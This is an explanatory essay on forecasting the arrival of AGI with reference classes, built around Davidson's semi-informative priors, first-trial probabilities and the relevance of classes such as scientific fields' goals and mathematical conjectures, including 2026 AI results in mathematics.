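# Weighting reference classes of uncertain relevance when forecasting how long AGI will take to develop

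## The forecasting problem and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the whole range of human mental work, though definitions vary. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Tom Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This could be a single system or a collection of narrower systems that together cover the tasks. The start of AI research is usually dated to 1956 at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since.

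Most attempts to forecast AGI start from what current AI systems can do, how fast they improve, and how much computing power they need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this inside-view reasoning. An outside-view forecast sets these details aside and is based on how long other ambitious projects took. It requires a reference class, a group of past cases used to estimate the chance or duration of a new one. Someone planning a railway tunnel might look up thirty finished tunnels, see how late each one opened, and expect a similar delay.

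The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the theory behind reference class forecasting in the 1970s. They found that planners tend to underestimate costs and completion times because they concentrate on the plan in front of them and neglect the record of similar plans. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how project managers now correct for this. They find a class of similar past projects, establish how those projects' outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. The forecaster moves the best guess toward the class average and widens the range around it to match the spread of the class, without trying to predict the particular events that will delay the work.

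Reference class forecasting works well for tunnels and dams because there are many past projects to count. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 similar projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) warns that the method does not apply to a nuclear plant whose design is radically different from past ones, or where there are too few comparable projects. Both problems apply to AGI, since nobody has built it before and no list of 30 similar projects exists.

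But AGI does belong to many looser classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash, one could use the crash rate of all aircraft, of that make, or of that airline over the past ten years. The rates differ, and nothing about the aircraft determines which one is right. AGI is likewise a hard problem in computer science, a technology that would automate a lot of work, and a long-standing goal of a scientific field. Each description gives a different set of past cases, with its own typical duration. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. AGI is an individual case, so better statistics offer limited help in forecasting it.

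Davidson responds by using several imperfect classes and judging how much each should count. He wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and framed its question with a thought experiment. Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956. Each year they learn how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. What chance should they give to AGI by some later date? The answer is a prior, a belief held before looking at more specific evidence. The thought experiment doesn't address how much this prior should count once there is direct evidence from AI systems.

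### Why total ignorance is a bad starting point

One could answer the question without reference classes. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely.

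*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes the rule using virtual trials. The forecaster starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, adds the real results, and uses the fraction of successes as the probability of success. Without the two virtual trials, a technology that does not exist yet would have zero successes in however many attempts, so its estimated chance of ever arriving would be zero.

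For AGI, a trial is one calendar year of research, starting with 1957. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied at the beginning. With no real trials yet, one success out of two virtual trials is 50%, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. As Davidson points out, everyone knows that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and the rule leaves that knowledge out. The 64 failures lower the estimate from a starting point that was much too high, so the 20% is too high as well.

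A second fault is that the results depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length, even when the amount of research is the same. The chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson keeps the counting from Laplace's rule but changes the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before any failure, that the first trial succeeds. If this probability is written as 1/N, Laplace's rule fixes N at 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, which he bases on four real reference classes.

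He also lets the number of virtual successes vary. Call it v. If a fraction 1/N of the virtual trials are successes, there must be vN virtual trials in total. After n real failures the successes still number v, and the trials number vN + n. The chance of success in the next year is therefore v/(vN + n), or

1/(N + n/v).

The smaller v is, the faster failures lower the estimate. Suppose the estimated annual chance starts at 1/100 and a century of research fails. With v = 1, the estimate falls to 1/200. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/110, which Davidson considers too small a change because a century of failure would be somewhat surprising if the annual chance really were 1/100. With v = 0.1, it falls to 1/1100, which he considers far too large a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

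The number of virtual successes to use also depends partly on reference classes. If AGI closely resembled one class whose members were all about equally difficult, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty from the outset and should use more virtual successes. If AGI is only loosely linked to several very different classes, the forecaster should use fewer. The number makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success and 4.7% with two.

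With v = 1, the forecast for any stretch of years takes one line. After n failures the next year succeeds with chance 1/(N + n), so it fails with chance (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, n goes up by one, and the year after that fails with chance (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Multiply these fractions together for m years and nearly everything cancels, because each numerator matches the denominator before it. The chance that all m years fail is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtract that from 1, and the chance of success within the next m years is

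m/(N + n + m − 1).

In Davidson's central case, N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, so the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure in his report. Epoch AI's explainer mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability. The 4% is his probability of AGI by 2036, and his first-trial probability is 1/300, or about 0.3%. With N = 2, the formula gives Laplace's 50%, 91% and 20%.

By the same formula, when n is zero, the chance of success reaches one half after m = N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to arrive within 299 years. Most people will find it easier to argue about that belief than about the chance of success in one particular year.

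It also solves the slicing problem if the forecaster picks N to fit a claim about a span of time. For example, the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years requires N = 181 with yearly trials and N = 2161 with monthly trials. Both give about a 36% chance of AGI within the first century.

Davidson's published figures are for AGI by the end of 2036 if there was none by the end of 2020. From here on, figures that are not his are based on there still being none by the end of 2026. Then n = 70 and m = 10, and with N = 300 the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator is unchanged because the failed and remaining years still add up to 80. The forecast is lower only because fewer years remain in which AGI could arrive.

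The least believable assumption is that the chance of success stays constant. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried, and AGI was surely less achievable in 1957 than in 2027. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic, but argues that the formula can be treated as a probability distribution over how long AGI might take, without any reference to trials, and that other sensible distributions give similar answers. If the annual chance stays at 1/300 instead of falling with each failure, his figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. If every year from 1956 onward gets an equal share of probability, it becomes 5.3%.

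Those two checks are only partly reassuring, because neither has a chance that rises over time, as the light bulb example suggests. Davidson tested that possibility separately, with models in which several problems must all be solved before AGI exists. He expects alternatives to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this is not conclusive. The choice of N can change the result much more: going from 1/100 to 1/1000 lowers his forecast from 8.9% to 1.5%.

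### From several classes to one number

So nearly everything depends on N, and reference classes are how Davidson proposes to choose it. He sets out three steps:

1. List the reference classes that might bear on how difficult AGI is and how long it will take. Each should bring out a different feature of the project.
2. For each class, use data and intuition to derive a constraint, meaning a bound or a point estimate for the first-trial probability.
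3. Weight each constraint by the relevance of its class, meaning how far its cases inform us about the difficulty and duration of developing AGI. Then combine the constraints, either with a formal weighted sum or more loosely.

The second and third steps can conflict, because a class with excellent data may have little to do with AGI, and a highly relevant class may have hardly any data. Davidson thinks there may be no class that does well on both counts. In that case, he would still use the available classes but treat each constraint as only suggestive, hoping that several weak arguments together narrow the range.

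He illustrates the procedure with a toy example that uses invented numbers and leaves out most of the reasoning a real analysis would need.

The example begins with hard computer science problems. Suppose about 25% of them are solved within 20 years of effort. If AGI is typical of the class, it should have had a 25% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of work on it. Setting 20/(N + 19) equal to 1/4 gives N = 61, so this class suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/60.

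The next reference class is new technologies that lead to the automation of a wide range of tasks. If developments with an impact comparable to AGI's have happened less than once a century on average, the chance of one in any given year is below 1%. This class therefore suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100, with no lower limit.

The last class is ambitious milestones that an academic field of science or engineering is trying to reach. If it is not that rare for a field to succeed after a few decades of sustained work, AGI should have had more than a 5% chance of arriving in the field's first 50 years. Setting 50/(N + 49) equal to 1/20 gives N = 951, so this class implies a first-trial probability above roughly 1/1000, with no upper limit.

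These three constraints cannot all be right. The estimate from hard computer science problems, 1/60, is well above the ceiling of 1/100 from automating technologies, so the forecaster has to decide which class to trust more, based on how relevant each is to AGI. Davidson imagines someone who finds the other two classes somewhat relevant but gives less weight to hard computer science problems, because they think AGI is more like a large collection of such problems than any single one. This person largely sets aside the 1/60 estimate and ends up with a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100.

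The formula turns each of these values into a forecast:

| First-trial probability | Median wait, judged in 1956 | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/61 (hard computer science problems) | 60 years | 11% | 7.1% |
| 1/100 (ceiling from automating technologies) | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central choice) | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
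| 1/1000 (floor from goals of scientific fields) | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

A forecaster who relied only on hard computer science problems would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7.1%, given no AGI by the end of 2026. Discounting that class lowers the forecast to at most 5.6%. The remaining forecasts range from 0.9% to 5.6%, a factor of six, and the toy example gives no reason to prefer either end.

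## What each candidate class says about AGI

The toy example used invented numbers. For his actual forecast, Davidson derived constraints from four reference classes. He chose them because each gave a meaningful constraint, and he tried to include some that would raise the forecast and some that would lower it. He does not claim they are the four most relevant classes. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could choose first-trial probabilities three times higher or lower. That range alone, applied to his central estimate of 1/300, gives probabilities from 1.0% to 5.6% for AGI by the end of 2036.

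| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | below 5.6%, or below 2.6% |
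| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

### Feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build

Organised research has produced major advances in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, transport, communication, information and energy. Davidson lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He argues that AGI belongs in this class because experts regard it as possible in principle and several well-funded organisations are trying to build it. If so, it would be strange to give the field only a tiny chance of achieving one of its central aims within a century of sustained effort.

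Davidson's floor for the first-trial probability is about 1/3000, which the formula gives for a 3% chance of success in the first 100 years. His conservative estimate, which is also his central value, is 1/300, based on a 25% chance in 100 years. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, based on a 50% chance in 50 years.

Taken at face value, the 11 examples give a different figure from any of these. Their median of 75 years corresponds to N = 76, and so to a 6.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson's conservative estimate is about four times lower than 1/76 because he adjusts for selection bias. The list contains only technologies that exist, so a field that worked on something for a century without success has no completion time and cannot affect the median. The 75 years therefore describes how long successful efforts took, and forecasters don't yet know whether AGI will be one of them.

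With N = 76, the chance of success within a century is 57%. It falls to 25% if the 11 successes came out of about 25 serious attempts and the other 14 were hopeless, and to the 3% floor if they came out of about 195 attempts and the rest were hopeless. Which total is nearer the truth depends on how many serious research programmes went nowhere, and on what counts as serious. A historian could try to count them. Without such a count, the choice between 1/300 and 1/3000 depends largely on a guess about how many failures have been forgotten.

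Unfinished projects cause a related problem. If two fields both began in 1950, and one needs 50 years to reach its goal while the other needs 150, only the faster one can appear on a list of completed projects made in 2020. Practical fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s, would be missing from such a list even though it hasn't failed. Leaving out slow projects makes the typical duration look shorter than it is, even if they all eventually succeed.

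The class is also defined with vague words like "ambitious" and "serious", as Davidson concedes. Someone who read them strictly could drop several of the 11 examples or add others. STEM fields differ in how often they succeed, and AGI may be harder than most of what they have achieved. Davidson still considers this the most informative of his classes.

Errors at the top of the range affect the forecast less than errors at the bottom. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/50 multiplies it by six but only triples the forecast, because the years of failure since 1956 count more heavily against a higher starting probability. Those failures hold the forecast to about 12% however high the first-trial probability was. They don't limit errors at the low end in the same way, and lowering the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/3000 cuts the forecast to about an eighth. The number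 of forgotten failures, which nobody knows well, therefore matters more than whether the optimistic estimate should be 1/50 or 1/30.

### High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020

If AGI deserves a decent chance because a serious field is trying to build it, so does every other technology in the same position. Someone could make the same argument for treatments that halt ageing, or for fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson worries that a forecaster who applied the method to all of them might predict an unbelievable number of breakthroughs.

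Davidson supposes that scientific and engineering fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each gets the optimistic 1/50 and has 64 years of failure behind it, as AI did, the formula gives it an 8.1% chance of arriving in the next ten years. The expected total is then 0.8 breakthroughs per decade, or about one every 12 years. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, and from this he derives his conservative cap of 1/100. If the right expectation is below 0.25, the cap falls to 1/300.

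This class is a consistency check on the method. It has no finished cases and no durations to average. Its inputs are a count of technologies and an opinion about how many of them should appear in a decade.

Small changes to the number of technologies counted have drastic effects. An expectation of 0.5 from ten technologies means 5% each, and an expectation of 0.25 means 2.5% each. Davidson's two caps match the formula if the fields had already worked without success for about 90 years. With the same 90 years, counting 20 technologies instead of ten lowers the cap of 1/100 to 1/300. Counting only five removes the cap, since each technology may then have a 10% chance, which is about the most the formula allows after 90 years of failure. The caps also depend on the length of the history. They would be about 1/127 and 1/327 with AI's 64 years, and 1/191 and 1/391 for brand-new fields.

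The cap also applies to the average probability across the listed technologies, so AGI's own probability could be higher. Someone who thinks AGI is easier than the other nine could give it 9.5% for the decade and the others 4.5% each, and the total would still be 0.5. Ruling that out would require a separate argument that AGI is at least as hard as the others.

Davidson thinks the check is sound in principle, since nobody should trust a method that gives silly results elsewhere, but he puts very little weight on the exact numbers. That seems right. The check makes it awkward to assign 1/50 to AGI and to everything like it, but it doesn't help much in choosing a value between 1/100 and 1/300.

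### Developments that transformed work and society

People often object to AGI forecasts on the ground that anything with such enormous consequences is unlikely to arrive soon. Davidson quantifies this objection by using history to estimate how often a technology transforms work and society. AGI must be less likely in any given year than a transformative development of some kind, so this frequency sets a ceiling on the chance of AGI. He assumes that two such developments have happened so far and gets a ceiling of 1/130 per year.

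The ceiling depends heavily on how one counts time. Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformative development in a year is proportional to that year's technological progress, so a modern year counts for far more than an ancient one. Technology changed very slowly for most of the past 10,000 years, and counting every calendar year equally would give one event every 5,000 years, which would make AGI look very unlikely. Elsewhere in his report, Davidson weights years by technological progress for a different purpose, and the period from 5000 BC to 1956 comes to only 139 trials. Adding the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 gives 203 trials, so two events is about one per 100 modern years, close to his 1/130.

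The forecast also depends on counting two past cases. With the same weighting, counting only one gives a ceiling of 1/260 and a forecast of at most 2.9%, while counting three gives 1/87 and at most 6.0%. Historians could disagree about whether farming, the steam engine, electricity and the computer each belong on the list. Even if they agreed on two, the sample would be tiny. If such developments arrive at random at a steady rate per unit of progress, seeing two is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from about 1/1070 to 1/36.

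Davidson says that the number of past developments with an impact comparable to AGI's is very small and possibly zero. If it is zero, forecasters have no historical frequency to use. One forecaster might then lower the ceiling further, while another might ignore the class on the grounds that history provides no evidence about kinds of events that have never occurred.

A ceiling is also of limited use, because first-trial probabilities of 1/131 and 1/100,000 both satisfy it. The class therefore gives no reason to prefer the central 1/300 to something slightly below 1/130. If one accepts the ceiling, though, it excludes the optimistic 1/50 and even the 1/76 derived by taking the list of 11 technologies at face value.

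### Notable mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has a dataset of mathematical conjectures, which Bergal describes in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. In 2014 the researchers collected conjectures that Wikipedia refers to and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In 2020 they updated the entries for conjectures whose status had changed.

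They then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics for estimating how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of the study. Suppose 100 conjectures are still open 50 years after being posed, and mathematicians resolve two in the following year. The survival rate for that year of age is 98%. The estimator calculates a rate for every other year of age in the same way and multiplies the rates together. A conjecture that is 30 years old and still open contributes to the first 30 years and then drops out of the calculation. Open problems therefore count as evidence of difficulty, which the list of 11 finished technologies could not include.

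The resulting curve is close to an exponential, with half of the remaining open conjectures resolved every 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 1/169 chance of being resolved in any given year, which Davidson rounds to 1/170.

Bergal lists several ways the sample could mislead. Wikipedia covers conjectures that people remember, and old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if they were solved, which would make mathematical progress look faster than it is. Especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make it look slower. Recently solved ones may also be easier to remember. Few data points support the last hundred years of the curve. These biases would skew the estimate in different directions, so it is hard to say whether 117 years is too long or too short.

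The forecast also depends on how a forecaster converts the half-life into a first-trial probability. An exponential curve implies that an old conjecture is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. In Davidson's formula, the chance drops with every failure, so a first-trial probability of 1/170 gives a median wait of 169 years, well above the 117 in the data. Matching the median instead would mean choosing 1/118, which would raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 4.0% to 5.1%. Keeping the annual chance constant, as the curve implies, would give just under 6% from the same data.

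The data on mathematical conjectures are good, but their relevance to AGI is uncertain. AI Impacts suggested that the class could be informative to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics. Davidson doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI and ranks the class as the least informative of the four.

### What happened to the conjecture record in 2026

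The figure of 1/170 describes conditions that changed in 2026, when AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) finds no precedent for this in the history of science.

By August 2026 mathematicians were describing a phase transition in what AI models could do, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported after OpenAI announced ten advances by a single unreleased model. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the work took weeks, and the average solution needed computing power equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. At the AI Impacts rate, about 4,000 open conjectures should produce about 24 resolutions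 a year.

It isn't clear what rate should replace 1/170. The 372 problems are 9% of those that OpenAI posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. Counting only the full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%. The same release included proofs for 90 problems on a list of the 500 most important, or 18%.

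These percentages differ partly because they come from different lists of problems. AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia. The 4,000 are the problems that OpenAI posed to its agents. The list of 500 comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), where language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. A problem could be prominent on one of these lists and absent from another. OpenAI has also released no data on which problems its model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times points out, so outsiders can't tell whether those problems are harder or just different. A burst of solutions may also not last, because if AI systems solve the problems that suit them first, they will solve the rest at a lower rate.

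Even if all these lists agreed, there would be a more basic reason to leave out the new rate. In the original analogy, a conjecture stands for AGI, and the mathematicians working on it stand for AGI researchers. The data measure how long people take to solve a hard intellectual problem. In the 2026 figures, AI does much of the solving, so they measure how good AI has become at mathematics. That is direct evidence from AI systems, which the person who went into isolation in 1956 isn't allowed to see.

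The new rate is a poor fit for the formula. If AI systems kept solving even 6% of the remaining problems each month, they would solve 52% in a year. Using 52% as the first-trial probability would imply that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year, the same absurd implication that led to the rejection of Laplace's rule. The rate describes progress in 2026 and has no bearing on what anyone should have believed in 1956. A forecaster who used it anyway, and later raised the forecast again because AI systems are so good at mathematics, would be counting the same evidence twice.

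It is also unclear what mathematical ability implies about the remaining distance to AGI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's Claude models. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers two interpretations of the proof. It could foreshadow faster progress in AI research, which uses similar mathematics, or the ability behind it may not reach far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Choosing between these interpretations requires an argument about how AI systems work, which can't be drawn from a table of conjectures and dates.

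So 1/170 should stay as a description of unaided human work up to about 2020, but it will be hard to update. If an AI system settles a conjecture in 2026 that people working alone would have settled in 2040, we will know only that they would have taken until after 2026. The Kaplan–Meier method can treat the conjecture as still open in 2026, but this assumes that the conjectures AI settles are otherwise typical. If AI mostly settles the ones that people were about to solve anyway, the remaining conjectures will be unusually hard, and human mathematicians will look slower than they were.

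The Riemann hypothesis is a rare case in which we may be able to observe both the AI-aided and unaided times. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI assistance, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November. If it holds up, the unaided time for the conjecture was also about 167 years. Few other problems will have a second proof so soon after the first, especially now that mathematicians can ask an AI before they spend years on a problem.

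The cap from technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 could also stop holding. It depends on the belief that a decade should bring fewer than half a transformative technology on average, which comes from a period when people did all the research. If AI speeds up research in other fields as it has in mathematics, a decade with two or three such technologies would no longer count against the method. Keeping the cap at its 2020 level is consistent with the thought experiment, but this cap also describes the pace of research without AI's help.

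### Classes that the reviewers suggested

Reviewers of the report proposed other classes, which Davidson lists without working out their first-trial probabilities. Rough attempts to estimate these probabilities have the same problems.

One proposed reference class is extremely hard ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon. People have achieved only one of the six, flying to the moon. If we treat this as a one-in-six chance of success over 2,000 years of trying, the first-trial probability is about 1/10,000, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 0.1%. The selection bias is the opposite of that in the list of 11 technologies. Ambitions like these come to mind because they remain out of reach, while old wishes that came true, such as speaking to someone across an ocean, now seem ordinary and get left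 out. The 2,000-year figure is also doubtful, because Davidson counts a year as a trial only if it contains sustained research, and the moon landing came less than 50 years after the first liquid-fuelled rocket flew.

Another proposal is the time from a technology's inception to its realisation, with computers and flight as examples. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, which suggests 1/100. Flight took over 2,000 years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which suggests less than 1/2000. The forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because the computer example starts with an engineer's design and the flight example with a dream. A forecaster has to choose AGI's starting point by the same rule as the example they use. If flight began with the Greeks, then AGI began with the first stories about artificial people, and far more than 70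 years of failure have passed.

A third suggested class is hard business problems. It would include cases where money and organisation matter as much as science, as they do for AGI. But forecasters would have to decide what counts as solving a business problem, and companies drop problems for commercial reasons, so a dropped problem is weak evidence about whether more years of effort would have solved it.

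The remaining two proposals equate AGI with a point on a long-run trend. One uses automation, with AGI arriving when machines do 90% of the jobs that exist today. The other uses the growth of the world economy, with AGI arriving when output passes some milestone. Each provides a single curve, which the forecaster has to assume will keep its shape, rather than a set of cases with separate durations. Both also forecast a different event from AGI in Davidson's sense. Such AGI could exist for years before employers adopted it widely enough to automate 90% of jobs, and the world economy could pass almost any milestone without AGI if growth continued for long enough.

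## Judging how relevant a class is

The classes considered so far give a chance of AGI by the end of 2036 ranging from 0.1%, for extremely hard ancient ambitions, to 7.8%, for the optimistic estimate from technologies that serious fields are trying to build. To choose between them, a forecaster has to judge how closely AGI resembles the cases in each class. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method, gave no guideline beyond using similar cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) makes the choice of class the first of five steps and describes it as "both art and science".

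### Tests of relevance

Two cases can be alike in many ways that have no effect on the outcome. In 2020, forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated the chance that Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would still be alive on 1 January 2021. A comment under *Multitudinous outside views* (David Manheim, 2020) describes a disagreement between two of them. One started from the death rate of 58-year-old women in the United States, a class that matched Maxwell in age, sex and country. That rate gave a 0.3% chance of death, and this forecaster thought 10% was implausibly high. The other thought the death rate was a poor place to start, because most of what mattered in Maxwell's case had nothing to do with natural death.

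A reference class for AGI should match it on the features that affect how long a project takes. One is the type of goal, which determines what counts as finishing. Mathematicians have settled a conjecture once someone finds an argument that others can check, but AGI in Davidson's sense must also cost no more than a person. Practical fusion power is closer to AGI in this respect, because physicists can already fuse atoms but still have to get useful power out at a reasonable cost.

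A class's relevance also depends on whether its members are feasible. Experts regard AGI as possible in principle, whereas soothsaying may be impossible. A class that includes soothsaying mixes up how long things take with whether they can be done at all. Conjectures mostly avoid this problem because a disproof also counts as a resolution, so even a false conjecture can appear in the data as a success.

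The size of the effort is harder to match. The formula counts each calendar year as one trial, however many people are working. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, which raised the central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Using increases in the computing power behind the largest AI systems raised it to 15%. These definitions require reference classes with data on effort as well as dates. The conjecture data include only dates, so we can't tell from them whether a conjecture went for decades with hardly anyone working on it.

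How long a project takes also depends on how many separate problems it involves. If AGI requires solving many, the time taken to solve one is a poor guide to the total, which is why the imagined forecaster in the toy example discounted hard computer science problems.

Even a class that matches AGI on all these features gives little guidance if its members vary enormously in difficulty. The formula captures this variation through the number of virtual successes. With v virtual successes and a low first-trial probability, the standard deviation of the annual chance of success is about 1/√v times its average. One virtual success therefore fits a class whose members' annual chances have a standard deviation about equal to their average, while ten fits a class where the standard deviation is about a third of the average.

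By this test, the mathematical conjectures look surprisingly uniform in difficulty. If some were much easier than others, mathematicians would settle the easy ones first, and the rate of resolution would fall as the conjectures aged. The AI Impacts curve is close to an exponential, which has a constant rate. This isn't conclusive, because growth in the number of mathematicians could be hiding a fall, and it doesn't show that AGI resembles a conjecture.

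A forecaster can usually get a closer match by narrowing the class, but having fewer cases makes the estimate less precise. Davidson's 11 technologies, for example, had a median completion time of 75 years. If durations follow an exponential distribution, and selection bias is ignored, sampling error alone puts the typical duration between about 45 and 150 years, at the 95% level, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 between 4.3% and 8.0%. If the forecaster keeps only the three technologies most like AGI, and these happen to have the same typical duration, the range widens to about 30 to 360 years, and the forecast to between 2.3% and 9.0%. Narrowing the class is worthwhile only if the eight discarded technologies would have caused a bigger error than the added sampling error.

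It also helps to replace AGI with another technology and compare the two. A comment on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's report, suggests mind reading or highly accurate forecasts of events more than ten years away. Someone who thinks AGI is likelier than mind reading must be relying on a feature that the classes leave out. They can then identify that feature and look for past cases that share it. This test only works for large differences. Davidson says such judgements would probably not change if AGI were defined as slightly easier or harder.

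### Relevance and data quality

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on Milford Haven in the UK, which they considered the most comparable site. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use the case to show how people pick one analogy and stop looking. The officials may have been right that no other site was more similar, but Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

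Mathematical conjectures have the opposite fault, with good data but doubtful relevance. More data reduces sampling error but not the error from using the wrong kind of case. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks AGI could be ten times easier or harder than a typical conjecture. Then even unlimited data on conjectures would leave the first-trial probability anywhere between 1/17 and 1/1700, and the forecast between 10% and 0.6%. Suppose the same forecaster thinks AGI is within a factor of three of what scientific fields usually achieve, and that poor data add an independent error of a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, these combine to a factor of about 3.7. Around the central 1/300, that gives forecasts from 6.3% to 0.8%, a narrower range than for conjectures despite the worse data.

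Davidson rates each class by how informative it is, which combines its relevance with the quality of its data. The table separates the two.

| Reference class | Relevance to AGI | Data | Davidson's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | High | 11 successes; failures missing | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Moderate, if impact indicates difficulty | Very few comparable cases, possibly none | Somewhat informative |
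| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | High in principle | No finished cases | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Doubtful | Best of the four | Least informative |

Davidson gives feasible technologies the top relevance rating because a serious field is trying to build AGI, and he thinks this clearly affects the chances of success.

The class of technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 comes third, but its low rating reflects doubts about the numbers far more than doubts about relevance. Davidson considers this consistency check highly relevant in principle. However, he finds it hard to turn into a clear objection and is unsure what constraint a fuller analysis would produce.

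Forecasters who use Davidson's ratings as relevance weights would penalise this class twice for its poor data if they gave it a low weight because he calls it weakly informative and then also widened its range.

### Does impact tell us anything about difficulty?

Davidson believes that a technology's impact is relevant to how difficult it is likely to be to develop. The relevance rating for developments that transformed work and society depends on this premise, which many people would dispute.

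The premise is somewhat intuitive. People look hard for inventions that would make them rich or powerful, so they have probably found most of the easy ones. A very valuable technology that still doesn't exist is therefore more likely to be hard to develop. Impact and difficulty could also have a common cause. AGI would have an enormous impact because it could do so many kinds of work, and such a machine is presumably harder to build than one that does a single job.

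However, a technology isn't harder to build just because it would be useful. The shipping container is a simple steel box, but it changed world trade. Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove and changed very little outside mathematics. A large reward also attracts money and talent, which should make a technology arrive sooner. The argument that somebody would already have found an easy invention applies only to things people could have attempted for a long time. Nobody could have tried to write an AGI program before the first digital computer, which dates from 1945.

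The disagreement is about why transformative developments have been so rare. If many people attempted them and nearly all failed because the work was so hard, their rarity is a good reason to lower the forecast probability of AGI. If instead very few fields aimed at anything so consequential, and those that did succeeded about as often as other fields, rarity is little evidence about a field that is already aiming at AGI, and the forecaster should return to the record of scientific fields in general. A list of past transformations can't show which explanation is right because it leaves out the failed attempts.

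If AGI would be more transformative than anything before it, as many people expect, the class is even harder to use, a complication Davidson notes. The premise linking impact to difficulty would then have to hold beyond the range of every known case, and nobody knows whether twice the impact means twice the difficulty or only slightly more.

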